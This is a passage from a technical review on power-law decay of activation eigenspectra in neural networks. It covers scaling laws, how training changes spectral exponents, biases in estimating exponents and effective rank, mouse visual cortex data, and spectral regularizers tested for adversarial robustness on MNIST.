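Together, the theorems imply a compromise, because a small α gives a weak error bound and a large α makes training slow. Agrawal and colleagues describe the good region as one where α is neither too high nor too low. However, neither formula has a threshold at α = 1. The error bound and the training time both change steadily with α, so the best compromise depends on how much training is feasible. Ignoring constants, T updates are enough for convergence up to α = ln T / ln N. With N = 1,000 examples, this limit is 0.67 for 100 updates, 1 for 1,000 updates and 2 for a million.

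The convergence limit is based on the time gradient descent takes to learn every direction, but a target confined to the first ten directions needs only about 10^α updates, or 100 at α = 2. Linear regression can also avoid this limit, since standard methods solve it directly without gradient descent.

A different weakness of the error bound is that it omits the target. In the earlier table, steeper decay increased the error for a target in the tail, but this bound improves with α for every target. The two results are compatible only if the constant hidden in the O depends on the target. It plausibly does, because a target in low-variance directions needs very large weights. A bound that grows with those weights may be useless in practice.

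Agrawal and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simulated regression in which test error was lowest near α = 1. When α was above 1, training error was high too. An exact fit existed because there were more features than examples, but gradient descent had evidently not reached it. The poor results at high α may therefore be due more to the length of training than to limits of the features themselves.

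They state that α cannot guarantee good performance. Shuffling which representation belongs to which image leaves the spectrum unchanged, but a linear readout can no longer find the labels. They still maintain that good performance requires an α in the right range, and they support this with experiments on image models. The regression theory does not imply this requirement, because a target in the leading directions is learned almost perfectly at α = 2. If an exponent near 1 is needed in practice, the reason must lie in the tasks and networks that researchers use.

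### Recent work on scaling laws

A neural scaling law is a power-law decrease in a network's loss as data, model size or training time grows. Spectral theory offers a natural explanation, which is that features with a power-law spectrum produce power-law learning curves, but work from 2026 has weakened the case for this link.

In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) tracked the error during training on features with a power-law spectrum. The model learns directions with large eigenvalues first, and the test error can fall to a minimum and then rise again. The location of that minimum depends jointly on the spectral exponent, the regularization and the stopping time, so the best exponent depends on the other two.

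*From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) shows that a power-law spectrum is neither sufficient nor necessary for a power-law learning curve. If the target has exponentially little power in the slowly learned directions, the part of the loss that depends on the target falls faster than any power of training time, even when the spectrum is an exact power law. Eigenvalues that fall exponentially can also produce a power-law curve over a long period if the target's power is arranged to match. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) accordingly describes a task by a joint measure that records each eigenvalue together with the target's power along that direction.

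For language models, it is less clear that the spectrum of the data sets the scaling exponents. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports scaling laws in networks trained on random walks over graphs, even when the data contain no power-law correlations. It leaves open the possibility that a power law develops in the networks' internal activations and drives the loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how loss falls with the amount of text by measuring how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with longer context. With no adjustable parameters, its predictions closely matched the losses of small language models trained on two text collections.

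Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give the structure of the data a much smaller role, arguing that generic features of current language models determine the exponents for training time, width and depth, and that data mainly affects the coefficients. They focus on different exponents than Cagnetta and colleagues do, so both accounts could be right, but neither derives its exponents from the decay of an activation eigenspectrum.

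## How input data and training determine the exponent

Regression theory takes the spectrum of the features as given, but in a real network one obvious source of that spectrum is the data. According to *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023), the covariance spectra of real image datasets have roughly ten large eigenvalues, then a long range that decays as a power law with an exponent above 1, and finally a tail of small eigenvalues. If a network merely passes this pattern on, the power law in its features is not evidence of learning.

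### Untrained layers

An untrained network is a good place to look for inheritance, because its weights contain no information about any task. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that a random layer preserves the exponent of its inputs up to logarithmic factors. Their inputs are Gaussian, with covariance eigenvalues proportional to j^(−α) for some α above 1. The layer multiplies each input by a matrix of independent Gaussian weights and applies a polynomial of degree p to each of its d units. With high probability when d is large, the jth eigenvalue of the activations is of order

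$$\left(\frac{\log^{p-1}(j+1)}{j}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for ranks up to about d divided by a power of log d. At the remaining ranks the exponent is still α, but the bounds on the logarithmic factors are looser.

The logarithm comes from counting pairs of input coordinates. A quadratic activation turns a weighted sum of input coordinates into a weighted sum of their pairwise products, and the product of the coordinates with ranks r and s has variance proportional to (rs)^(−α). There are 236 pairs of different ranks for which rs is at most 100, so the 236th largest of these variances is proportional to 100^(−α), whereas an exact copy of the input spectrum would have 236^(−α) at that rank. The number of pairs for which rs is at most X grows as X log X, only slightly faster than X, so the exponent is still α.

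A hundred coordinates also form 4,950 pairwise products, so the power law can extend over many more ranks in the layer than in its inputs. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) had already identified this extension as the essential property of nonlinear feature maps. Neither the length of a power law nor its exponent is therefore a sign of learning.

The theorem covers only polynomials and Gaussian inputs, but simulations by Paquette and colleagues suggest that its result holds more widely. The spectra of ReLU layers also followed the input exponent over the leading ranks, and their spectra for CIFAR-10 photographs were within a few percent of those for Gaussian data with the same covariance.

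The condition α > 1 matters more. Below 1, the total variance grows with the number of inputs, and the parts of the polynomial with different degrees can form separate steps in the spectrum. With a cubic activation and α = 0.5, for example, the linear part fills the first ranks, one for each input dimension, and then the spectrum drops to the cubic part. Each part still decays with the input exponent, but a line fitted across the drop would have a different slope.

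Even when the input exponent α is above 1, it is preserved only in very large layers. Paquette and colleagues passed Gaussian data with α = 1.31 through one quadratic or cubic layer, fitted a line to ranks 11 to 200, and got exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. A researcher who measured 1.06 in a trained network might well report a 1/n spectrum, but here that value results from steeper inputs, random weights and a logarithmic factor.

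### Image classifiers before and after training

Paquette and colleagues also tracked the spectrum of CIFAR-10 through three kinds of network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every unit to every unit of the next layer; a convolutional network (CNN); and ResNet-20, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. They computed each layer's covariance over all 50,000 training images. They started the fit at rank 11 because, in trained networks, the leading eigenvalues reflect the averages of the ten image classes and would otherwise dominate the fit.

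Every layer's eigenspectrum was close to a power law over ranks 11 to 200. A straight line fitted to log eigenvalue against log rank accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the log eigenvalues (R² ≥ 0.97). The exponents differed a great deal, and the images themselves have an exponent of 1.35 over the same ranks.

| Network | α in untrained layers | Lowest α in an intermediate layer after training | α in last layer after training | Test accuracy |
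|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | Falls with depth to 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.53 | 58% |
| CNN | 1.05 to 1.39, last layer 1.05 | 0.56 | 1.46 | 87% |
| ResNet-20 | 1.13 to 1.34 | 0.33 | 1.40 | 84% |

The last layers of the untrained MLP and CNN have exponents of 0.95 and 1.05, much closer to 1 than after training. Taken literally, the generalization claim implies that the untrained networks have better features than the trained ones. The comparison depends on the range of ranks, and Paquette and colleagues warn that only slopes fitted over the same range are comparable. Still, an exponent near 1 is probably not enough by itself to indicate good features.

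Small design choices also change the exponent. An untrained MLP with tanh units, which smoothly squash their input to between −1 and 1, ended at 1.07 instead of 0.95. Adding layer normalization, which rescales each layer's activations, lowered the ReLU network's exponent to 0.70.

Training slowed the decay in the intermediate layers and sped it up in the last one, so a claim that training raises or lowers the exponent α is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

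### Lazy and feature learning

Whether training changes the spectrum depends on how far the weights move. In the lazy regime, the weights stay so close to their initial values that the features hardly change. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) explains that wide networks in this regime closely approximate regression with a fixed kernel. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, training changes the hidden layers substantially. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) shows that in deep linear networks, the regime depends on the architecture, the overall size of the initial weights, and their relative size in different layers.

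*Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) derives exactly how the exponent changes in a two-layer linear network with a very wide hidden layer. The network's inputs have variance λ_k proportional to k^(−α) along direction k. It learns to imitate a fixed linear map, the teacher, whose squared strength μ_k along the same direction is proportional to k^(−β). Here α describes only the inputs, and β describes the task. The network's output is divided by a constant γ₀, so with a larger γ₀ the weights must grow more before the output matches the teacher.

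The mechanism is easiest to see when only the first layer learns. Let σ_w² and σ_a² be the initial variances of the first-layer and second-layer weights, and let c = σ_a²/γ₀². After training for time t, the kth eigenvalue of the hidden layer is

$$\rho_k(t) = \sigma_w^2\lambda_k + \frac{\lambda_k\mu_k}{c}\left(1 - e^{-c\lambda_k t}\right)^2 .$$

The first term is the inherited spectrum. It is the only nonzero term at t = 0, so the exponent starts at α. Learning adds the second term, whose bracket is the fraction of the teacher's direction k that the network has learned so far.

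Early in training this fraction is about cλ_k t, which is larger for directions with more variance. Squaring it adds two factors of λ_k, making the learned term proportional to λ_k³μ_k, or k^(−(3α+β)). Where this term is larger than the inherited one, the spectrum is briefly very steep, because the network has learned much more about the leading directions than about later ones. Once the network has learned the later directions too, the fraction is 1 for all of them, the learned term is proportional to λ_kμ_k, and the exponent falls to α + β. At high enough ranks the teacher is so weak that the inherited term always dominates, and the exponent stays at α.

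For α = β = 1, the limiting values are 1 at the start, 4 during the steep phase and 2 at the end. We can compare these with the local exponent at a single rank, which is the slope of the spectrum around that rank. The table uses the formula above with the initial weights and γ₀ that Nakamuta and Teramae chose for their feature-learning simulations.

| Fraction of the teacher learned along direction 10 | Local exponent at rank 10 |
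|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.84 |
| 40% | 3.20 |
| 90% | 2.47 |
| 99% | 2.07 |
| 100% | 1.98 |

The exponent peaks at about 3.2, well short of 4, because learning is past its early phase by the time the learned term dominates at this rank.

When both layers learn, the final exponent can be lower. To match the teacher, the combined effect of the two layers along direction k has to be proportional to √μ_k. If the first layer does all the adjusting, its weights grow in proportion to √μ_k, and the variance they add is proportional to μ_k. If both layers grow together, each supplies only the square root of the combined effect, so the added variance is proportional to √μ_k and the exponent is α + β/2. With S = σ_w² + σ_a², the full solution gives a final spectrum of

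$$\rho_k(\infty) = \lambda_k\left[\sigma_w^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{S^2 + 4\gamma_0^2\mu_k} - S\right)\right].$$

Both layers grow substantially along the leading directions, where γ₀√μ_k is much larger than S. Along lower-ranked directions, most of the learning happens in the first layer and the exponent approaches α + β, if the second layer's initial weights were much larger than the first's. In the lazy regime, where γ₀ is small, the bracket stays close to σ_w² and the exponent stays close to α at every rank.

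The next table applies this formula to the two settings that Nakamuta and Teramae simulated, again with α = β = 1. Growth is the final variance along a direction divided by its initial variance.

| Rank | Growth, feature learning | Final exponent, feature learning | Growth, lazy | Final exponent, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 1.62 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 32 | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 1.77 | 1.005 | 1.00 |
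| 400 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.001 | 1.00 |

In the feature-learning setting, the formula predicts that learning shifts from both layers to mainly the first near rank 4, and that the spectrum returns to its inherited form near rank 400. These boundaries are too close together for the exponent to settle at 1.5 or 2 between them. The exponent equals 1.5 at rank 400 because learned and inherited variance are equal there and their exponents, about 2 and 1, average to 1.5, so its agreement with α + β/2 is a coincidence.

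### How far the model applies

Nakamuta and Teramae's solution closely matched the spectra measured in linear networks of finite width. They then trained a ReLU network with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 8,192 hidden units on the same kind of task. With feature learning, its exponent changed from α to α + β over a limited range of ranks, starting with the leading ones. In the lazy setting, it stayed near α. They measured the hidden units' values before the ReLU, so the results support the account of how the weights change but don't show how the nonlinearity then affects the spectrum.

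Two results from the CIFAR-10 networks do not fit this model. First, the local exponent in the model can never fall below that of the inputs, yet some intermediate layers in the trained CNN and ResNet-20 had exponents of 0.56 and 0.33, far below the images' 1.35. Second, training changed the slope over ranks 11 to 200, but in the model a ten-class task would alter at most ten eigenvalues, because a linear teacher with ten outputs acts along at most ten directions. Nakamuta and Teramae assume at least as many outputs as inputs and point out that the spectrum cannot otherwise change over a broad range of ranks. Depth and nonlinearity must therefore matter, and no comparable solution exists for networks with both.

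The model also assumes that the input and the teacher have the same principal directions. In the pretrained classifiers that Wei and colleagues studied, training improved alignment with the task, which suggests that the match is at best partial to begin with.

### Equal exponents with different causes

A task can produce a power law even when the inputs have no power-law structure. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed two-layer networks with white inputs, so only the target had power-law structure. The trained weights still acquired a structured spectrum, which depended on the target, the label noise and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The result concerns weight matrices, but it also applies to the first layer's activations before the nonlinearity because the inputs are white.

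The same exponent can arise in several ways. In the two-layer linear model, a hidden layer has α = 1 if it is lazy and its inputs have a 1/n spectrum. If the inputs are white, it also has α = 1 over the learned ranks when the task has β = 1 and learning occurs mainly in the first layer, or when the task has β = 2 and learning occurs in both layers. The untrained MLP reached 0.95 through inputs with a steeper spectrum and four random layers.

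The whitening experiment on mice in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer et al., 2019) rules out simple copying of image statistics, but it does not show that the exponent comes from learning or evolution. The random ReLU layer that Bietti and Mairal analysed involves no learning, and its exponent in the far tail is 1 + 3/d when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. Such inputs are white, and for large d the exponent is close to 1.

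A single exponent may also hide differences between ranks. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* fits a broken power law to the mouse recordings, which may be an example. However, the later ranks in that fit decay faster, whereas the inherited tail in the two-layer model decays more slowly than the learned part. Nakamuta and Teramae also cite studies in which the spectra of vision and language models changed during training.

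Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, provides a baseline for testing whether a measured spectrum contains anything beyond a power law. The theory assumes that each observed feature is a random mixture of hidden features with power-law variances, plus optional noise. It predicts the bulk of the spectrum, the positions of the few largest eigenvalues, and how much those eigenvalues should vary from sample to sample. A departure larger than this variation indicates additional structure. A good match, however, does not show whether the hierarchy of variances came from the images or from training. Separating the two requires the spectrum of the same architecture on the same images before training, which is often missing from studies that report α only for trained networks.

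## Errors in estimating exponents and effective rank

A trained network usually gives the same activations every time it receives the same image, so measuring its spectrum avoids the trial-to-trial noise of brain recordings. The estimates still contain error because the number of images is finite, and they also depend on how researchers arrange the activations in a matrix and which eigenvalues they fit. Some of these choices can change the estimated α by 0.2 or more.

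### Too few images

Eigenvalues from a finite sample are more spread out than the true ones. Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, so that every true eigenvalue is 1 and α is 0. In a sample of 4,000 inputs, some units will appear slightly correlated by chance, so the sample variance will be above 1 in some directions and below 1 in others. The eigenvalues will then slope downward when sorted from largest to smallest.

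Random matrix theory gives the size of the effect. If q is the number of units divided by the number of inputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that in a large sample from such a layer the eigenvalues fill the range from

$$(1-\sqrt{q})^2 \quad\text{to}\quad (1+\sqrt{q})^2 .$$

Here q is 1/4, so the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold spread, even though the true spectrum is flat. On log-log axes, a line fitted to all 1,000 ranks gives α ≈ 0.47, and one fitted to ranks 11 to 500 gives α ≈ 0.27.

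The range narrows slowly as the sample grows. With 100 inputs per unit, it is still 0.81 to 1.21. With only 250 inputs for the 1,000 units, at least 750 eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie roughly between 1 and 9. The bias also depends on width, which matters when comparing architectures. On the same 10,000 images, the eigenvalues would range from 0.60 to 1.50 for a flat layer of 512 units and from 0.30 to 2.11 for a flat layer of 2,048 units.

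Holzhausen and colleagues used white noise, whose true exponent is 0, to estimate the error in α. They computed the noise's spectrum, fitted a line as usual, and took the size of its slope as the error. The noise spectrum looked level up to about rank 500 and then dropped, so they were most confident in the shape of other spectra below that rank.

This check is cheap, but it can overstate the error for steeper spectra. To a first approximation, a sample of N inputs gives an average nth eigenvalue of

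$$\lambda_n\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\neq n}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_n-\lambda_j}\right).$$

For a 1/n spectrum with 1,000 units and 4,000 inputs, the estimated eigenvalues are 0.2% too high for the largest, about 6% too high for the hundredth, and about 28% too low for the 800th. In the flat layer, the largest is 125% too high. An exponent near 1 can therefore be fairly accurate if the fit leaves out the tail, but an exponent of 0.3 from a sample of the same size could be entirely an artefact.

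Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, correct the exponent itself. They assume the full population follows a power law, use random matrix theory to predict the eigenvalues a small sample should have, and choose the exponent whose prediction best matches the data. They designed the method for recordings with too few neurons, but too few images cause the same kind of distortion. Because the method assumes a single power law, it cannot detect a spectrum with a different shape.

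Some estimation errors remain however many images are used. In Fleig's hidden-feature model, the ranked spectrum follows the power law of the hidden features only at the top, even with unlimited samples. In simulations with 300 hidden features, 400 observed features and 800 samples, only 8 eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest when α was 1, and 17 when it was 2. This is a problem for anyone who treats a layer as a sample from a much wider one, as people implicitly do when they apply the infinite-width smoothness theorem.

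### Correcting the participation ratio

Small samples also bias the participation ratio, and here a correction exists that does not assume a power law. Chun, Canatar and colleagues, in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for P inputs and Q units sampled from a much larger population with true participation ratio γ, the usual estimate is approximately

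$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma} .$$

If the true dimensionality is 50, an estimate from 200 inputs and 100 units would be about 29. The smallest of these three numbers limits the estimate most, so a study with few inputs will report a low dimensionality even if the true value is high.

The denominator of the participation ratio is, in effect, the average squared similarity between the activations for pairs of inputs. The bias arises because the usual calculation also pairs each input with itself. These self-pairs are always highly similar, and they make up a fraction 1/P of all pairs. Repeated units cause the same problem. Chun and colleagues therefore compute both the numerator and the denominator by averaging only over terms in which all the inputs and all the units are different. Each average is then unbiased, but their ratio still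 has a small bias.

In simulations with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate was close to 50 over wide ranges of P and Q. On four sets of brain recordings, it changed less with sample size than the alternatives. Chun and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and layers with 4,096 units. Correcting only for the number of sentences worked as well as the full correction, as expected when every unit is available. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low in every layer, but it rose and fell with depth roughly as it should. Biased estimates can therefore still be used to compare layers, even when their absolute values are useless, provided every layer is given the same inputs.

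### Turning a layer into a matrix

Researchers usually subtract each unit's mean before computing the covariance. Fleig notes that for Gaussian samples this is exactly equivalent to discarding one sample. Omitting this step can have a large effect, because ReLU activations are never negative and their means can be far from zero. The uncentred matrix is the covariance matrix plus a term that points along the mean. Paquette and colleagues point out that adding this term leaves a power law's exponent unchanged, since it shifts later eigenvalues by at most one rank. But it can greatly reduce the participation ratio. For example, a 1/n spectrum with 1,000 eigenvalues has a participation ratio of 34, which falls to about 4 if the squared length of the mean equals the total variance and the mean does not point along a leading direction.

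Some researchers also rescale every unit to variance 1. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do this for mouse neurons in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*. If uncorrelated units have variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their spectrum is exactly 1/n before rescaling and flat afterwards.

For convolutional layers, researchers must also decide how to turn the output into feature vectors. These layers apply the same filters at every position in an image, so the output is a grid with a fixed number of channels at each position. Researchers can flatten the grid into one vector, average each channel over all positions, or treat a sample of positions as separate inputs. For standard images, the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels on a 7-by-7 grid. Flattening gives 100,352 features, more than the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, while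 averaging gives 2,048 features, or about 24 images per feature.

Sample size explains only part of the difference. Suppose the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each channel's variance over positions has a 1/n spectrum. Flattening gives α ≈ 1, because each eigenvalue of the 1/n spectrum appears once per channel. Averaging over positions gives α = 0, because only the equal channel variances remain. Both exponents are correct for the same layer, but the first describes the full activation map and the second describes only the channel averages.

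The measured spectrum also depends on the layer and the input images. Paquette and colleagues measured exponents from 1.13 to 1.34 across the layers of an untrained ResNet-20. When Holzhausen and colleagues trained a network with a penalty that favoured a 1/n spectrum, its activation spectrum followed a power law on CIFAR-10 photographs but was flat on white noise.

### Fitting the line

High ranks are closely spaced on a logarithmic axis. Of the ranks from 1 to 1,000, the last 900 occupy a third of the axis but make up 90% of the points. Ordinary least squares weights every point equally, so the fitted slope mostly reflects the tail, where sampling errors are often largest.

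The fit can matter a lot even without noise. Suppose the eigenvalues decay with an exponent of 0.5 up to rank 10 and 1.2 from there to rank 1,000.

| Ranks fitted | Weight of each rank | Fitted α |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Equal | 1.02 |
| 1–1,000 | Equal | 1.17 |
| 1–1,000 | 1/n | 0.98 |
| 11–1,000 | Equal | 1.20 |

Two of these four fits would be mistaken for a 1/n spectrum, although the true exponent is not close to 1 at any rank. The effect can be smaller on real images. Paquette and colleagues obtained an exponent of 1.29 for CIFAR-10 pixels over ranks 1 to 100 and 1.35 over ranks 11 to 200.

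Studies handle the crowding of points at high ranks in different ways. Pachitariu and colleagues fit ranks 10 to 500 and weight each by the inverse of its logarithm. This weight falls by a factor of only 2.7 over the range, so high ranks still dominate the fit. *Universality in mouse and human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) averages the spectrum within bins whose width grows exponentially, which spaces the points evenly on the logarithmic axis. Other studies, including *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues, 2022), fit the range where the plot looks linear. That is reasonable for measuring a slope, but because the range was chosen for its straightness, that straightness is not evidence for a power law.

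### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Many papers support a power law by reporting a high R² for the fitted line. In the example above, a single line through all 1,000 ranks has an R² of 0.997, even though the exponent changes from 0.5 to 1.2. Even the flat layer with 4,000 inputs gives an R² of about 0.88 over ranks 11 to 500. High values are easy to obtain because sorted eigenvalues can only fall with rank, and many falling curves are nearly straight over a limited range. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of human visual cortex, counted an area as following a power law if R² exceeded 0.6, a threshold that the flat layer would pass.

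Significance tests for the slope do not help either. Holzhausen and colleagues left them out because these tests check for any trend, and sorting guarantees one.

The best-known stricter tests for power laws come from a 2009 paper by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. They estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, measure the distance between the data and the fitted distribution, and check how often samples from a true power law would be at least as far away. These tests treat the data as independent draws from a probability distribution, such as the sizes of unrelated cities. But the eigenvalues of one covariance matrix tend to repel one another, so they are spaced much more regularly than independent draws, and a p-value that assumes independence can be badly wrong. The tests also assess whether data follow a power-law distribution, while a spectral power law relates each eigenvalue to its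 rank and need not involve random draws at all.

A more direct check is to measure whether the slope changes along the spectrum, as Nakamuta and Teramae did with local exponents in their two-layer model. If the slopes of two ranges differ by much more than each slope varies between separate sets of images, a single exponent describes the spectrum poorly.

### Rank exponents and density exponents

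Researchers who study weight matrices usually fit the density of the eigenvalues, meaning how many lie near each value, and they often call this exponent α too. The two exponents have a simple relation. If $\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$, the number of eigenvalues larger than λ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/\alpha}$. Differentiating gives the density,

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-(1+1/\alpha)} ,$$

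so the density exponent is 1 + 1/α.

| Rank exponent | Density exponent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 4/3 | 7/4 |
| 2 | 1.5 |

A larger rank exponent means that eigenvalues decay faster with rank, but a larger density exponent means that they decay more slowly. A paper that reports "α = 2" could therefore be describing a 1/n spectrum, if α is the density exponent, or a much steeper 1/n² spectrum, if α is the rank exponent. Pachitariu and colleagues had to convert between the exponents to compare their theory of neural activity with an earlier one. The earlier work gave a density exponent of 7/4, which corresponds to a rank exponent of 4/3, twice the 2/3 that their own theory predicts.

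The conversion only puts both numbers on the same scale. It does not make weight spectra comparable with activation spectra.

### The mouse spectrum revisited

The 1/n result for mouse visual cortex also depends on the estimator. Stringer and colleagues showed each image twice and used cross-validated principal component analysis, which finds the principal directions from one set of responses, then measures how much variance the two sets share along each direction. On average, noise that differs between repeats adds nothing to this shared variance. They estimated the exponent by fitting a line to ranks 11 to 500.

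Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that noise still tilts the directions estimated by the cross-validated method away from the true ones, so the variance along them does not equal the true eigenvalues. In simulations that matched the mouse recordings but had a known power law, the method consistently underestimated the exponent.

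Their alternative computes unbiased estimates of the average eigenvalue, the average squared eigenvalue and the averages of several higher powers, without estimating individual directions. It then finds the spectrum of a chosen form that best matches these averages. A single power law did not match them, and a broken power law fitted better in all seven recordings, even after allowing for its extra parameters. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues. For the rest, it averaged 1.20 across recordings, compared with 1.01 from the cross-validated method.

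This raises one estimate of dimensionality and lowers another. The participation ratio was 1.68 times the value for a 1/n spectrum, because the first ten eigenvalues are closer to equal. But only 357 directions were needed to explain 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under a 1/n spectrum, because the tail falls faster. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (November 2025), keeps the broken power law and describes the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested.

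The evidence against an exponent of exactly 1 is fairly strong, since Gauthaman and colleagues analysed the same recordings with a different estimator and obtained 1.19 ± 0.11. The evidence for a sharp break at rank 10 is weaker, because Pospisil and Pillow fitted two straight pieces, and a smoothly bending curve might fit as well. The smoothness theorem requires an exponent above 1 + 2/d, where d is the input dimension, so a tail exponent of 1.2 is compatible with it for any d above 10. But that exponent undermines the idea that cortex sits right at the limit, unless the relevant dimension of natural images is only slightly above 10.

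Other exponent estimates from mouse cortex have been revised in the opposite direction. Earlier studies reported exponents of 1 to 1.2 for spontaneous activity, which is recorded without any stimulus. Pachitariu and colleagues, including Stringer, found that the earlier method was biased upward in simulations, and they now report 0.7 to 0.85. They also used faster sensors and shorter time bins, so the estimator may not account for the whole change. Experiments that push artificial networks toward exactly 1/n are therefore using a target that later estimates from mouse cortex have not supported well.

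### What a study should report

To make an exponent comparable, a study should name the layer, state whether it measured activations before or after the nonlinearity, and explain how it handled positions in convolutional layers. It should give the number of units and images, the source of the images, and any centring or rescaling. It should also state the fitted ranks, how the fit weighted them, and whether α refers to rank or density.

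The simplest test for sampling bias is to repeat the measurement with half the images. If α changes noticeably, the full sample is probably too small as well. Pachitariu and colleagues did a similar check on their recordings and found that the exponents were stable as they varied the number of neurons and the recording length. For error bars, separate subsets of images are safer than the usual bootstrap, which draws images with replacement. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, so it makes the shortage of data worse. The standard error from the regression is also unsuitable because it treats neighbouring eigenvalues as independent.

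Estimates are easier to interpret alongside two baselines. One is the untrained network on the same images, and the other is white noise with the same number of inputs and units, which shows roughly how much slope sampling alone can produce. Publishing the full list of eigenvalues, only a few thousand numbers per layer, would help even more, because other researchers could then refit the exponent over any range or compute either measure of effective rank.

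## Experiments that force the spectrum toward a chosen exponent

A trained network's exponent reflects its data, architecture and training, so a link between exponent and robustness does not show that one causes the other. To test this, several groups added a spectral regularizer, a penalty in the training loss that pushes a layer's activation eigenspectrum toward a chosen shape, and checked whether the network became harder to fool. The results conflict. A 1/n spectrum helped on handwritten digits, steeper spectra often helped more, and the 1/n penalty did not help on small photographs.

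### A penalty for departing from 1/n

For a layer with N units, Nassar and colleagues add to the loss

$$R = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n \ge \tau}^{N}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2 + \max\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right], \qquad \gamma_n = \kappa\, n^{-1}.$$

Here λ_n is the layer's nth eigenvalue, γ_n is its target and β sets the strength of the penalty. They chose τ = 10 because the power law in mouse cortex began at about the tenth eigenvalue, and they set κ so that the target equals the actual eigenvalue at that rank. If the tenth eigenvalue is 0.5, the targets are 0.05 at rank 100 and 0.005 at rank 1,000. The penalty doesn't apply to the first nine eigenvalues. It also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations, since doubling them all multiplies the eigenvalues and their targets by the same factor.

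The second term further penalizes decay that is too slow. The first term is already asymmetric, because the ratio λ_n/γ_n cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit. Before the factor β/N is applied, an eigenvalue at twice its target adds 2 to the penalty, one at half its target adds 0.25, and one that has vanished adds only 1. The penalty therefore discourages slow decay strongly and fast decay weakly.

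Computing it is expensive. Finding the eigenvalues of a layer takes a number of operations proportional to N³, and training would need them for every batch of images. Nassar and colleagues instead compute the eigenvectors once per epoch (one pass through the training data), using the full training set. For each batch they then measure only the variance along these stored directions, which are the diagonal entries of

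$$V^\top \Sigma V ,$$

where V holds the stored eigenvectors and Σ is the batch's covariance matrix. Training adjusts the weights to bring these variances closer to their targets and treats the directions as fixed.

The shortcut works only if the true eigenvectors barely rotate within an epoch, so Nassar and colleagues used a small learning rate of 0.0001. Its advantage is that the variance along a direction chosen in advance does not have the bias of sample eigenvalues. Their batches were only about 1.5 times as large as the widest layer, and at that ratio the sample eigenvalues would span a 98-fold range even if the true eigenvalues were all equal.

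### Results on handwritten digits

Nassar and colleagues ran all their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Their simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 sigmoid units, with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using the statistics of the batch. With the penalty, its spectrum followed 1/n closely. It also kept more of its accuracy than an unregularized network under attacks by both the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), although it had never trained on adversarial images. The researchers say it fell far short of the best defences.

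It took many more directions to account for 90% of the variance in the regularized network than in the plain one, so the penalty seems to have spread the variance out. This is odd, because the smoothness theorem is a reason to avoid slow decay and does not obviously explain why *higher* dimensionality would improve robustness. However, the number of directions does not determine the slope of the tail.

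In a deeper perceptron, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, penalizing only the last hidden layer had no effect on robustness, while penalizing all three improved it. Even then, the spectra of the earlier layers moved toward 1/n without reaching it. The last hidden layer's exponent therefore cannot determine robustness, at least in this network. In a small convolutional network, penalizing the last hidden layer was enough, and penalizing the others as well added little.

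Nassar and colleagues also whitened the second hidden layer of the perceptron, which flattened that layer's spectrum and made the network more fragile. Adding the penalty to the third layer then restored a 1/n tail there but did not restore the robustness. Based on the theorem, they interpret this as evidence that a later layer cannot repair the smoothness of the code once an intermediate layer has broken it.

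The result may have a more ordinary explanation. Whitening divides the activity along each direction by its standard deviation, so in a layer with a 1/n spectrum it amplifies the thousandth direction about 32 times as much as the first. If the weak directions mostly carry fine detail, a small change to the image then has a much larger effect on all later layers. The experiment changed the layer's sensitivity along with its spectrum, so it cannot separate their effects.

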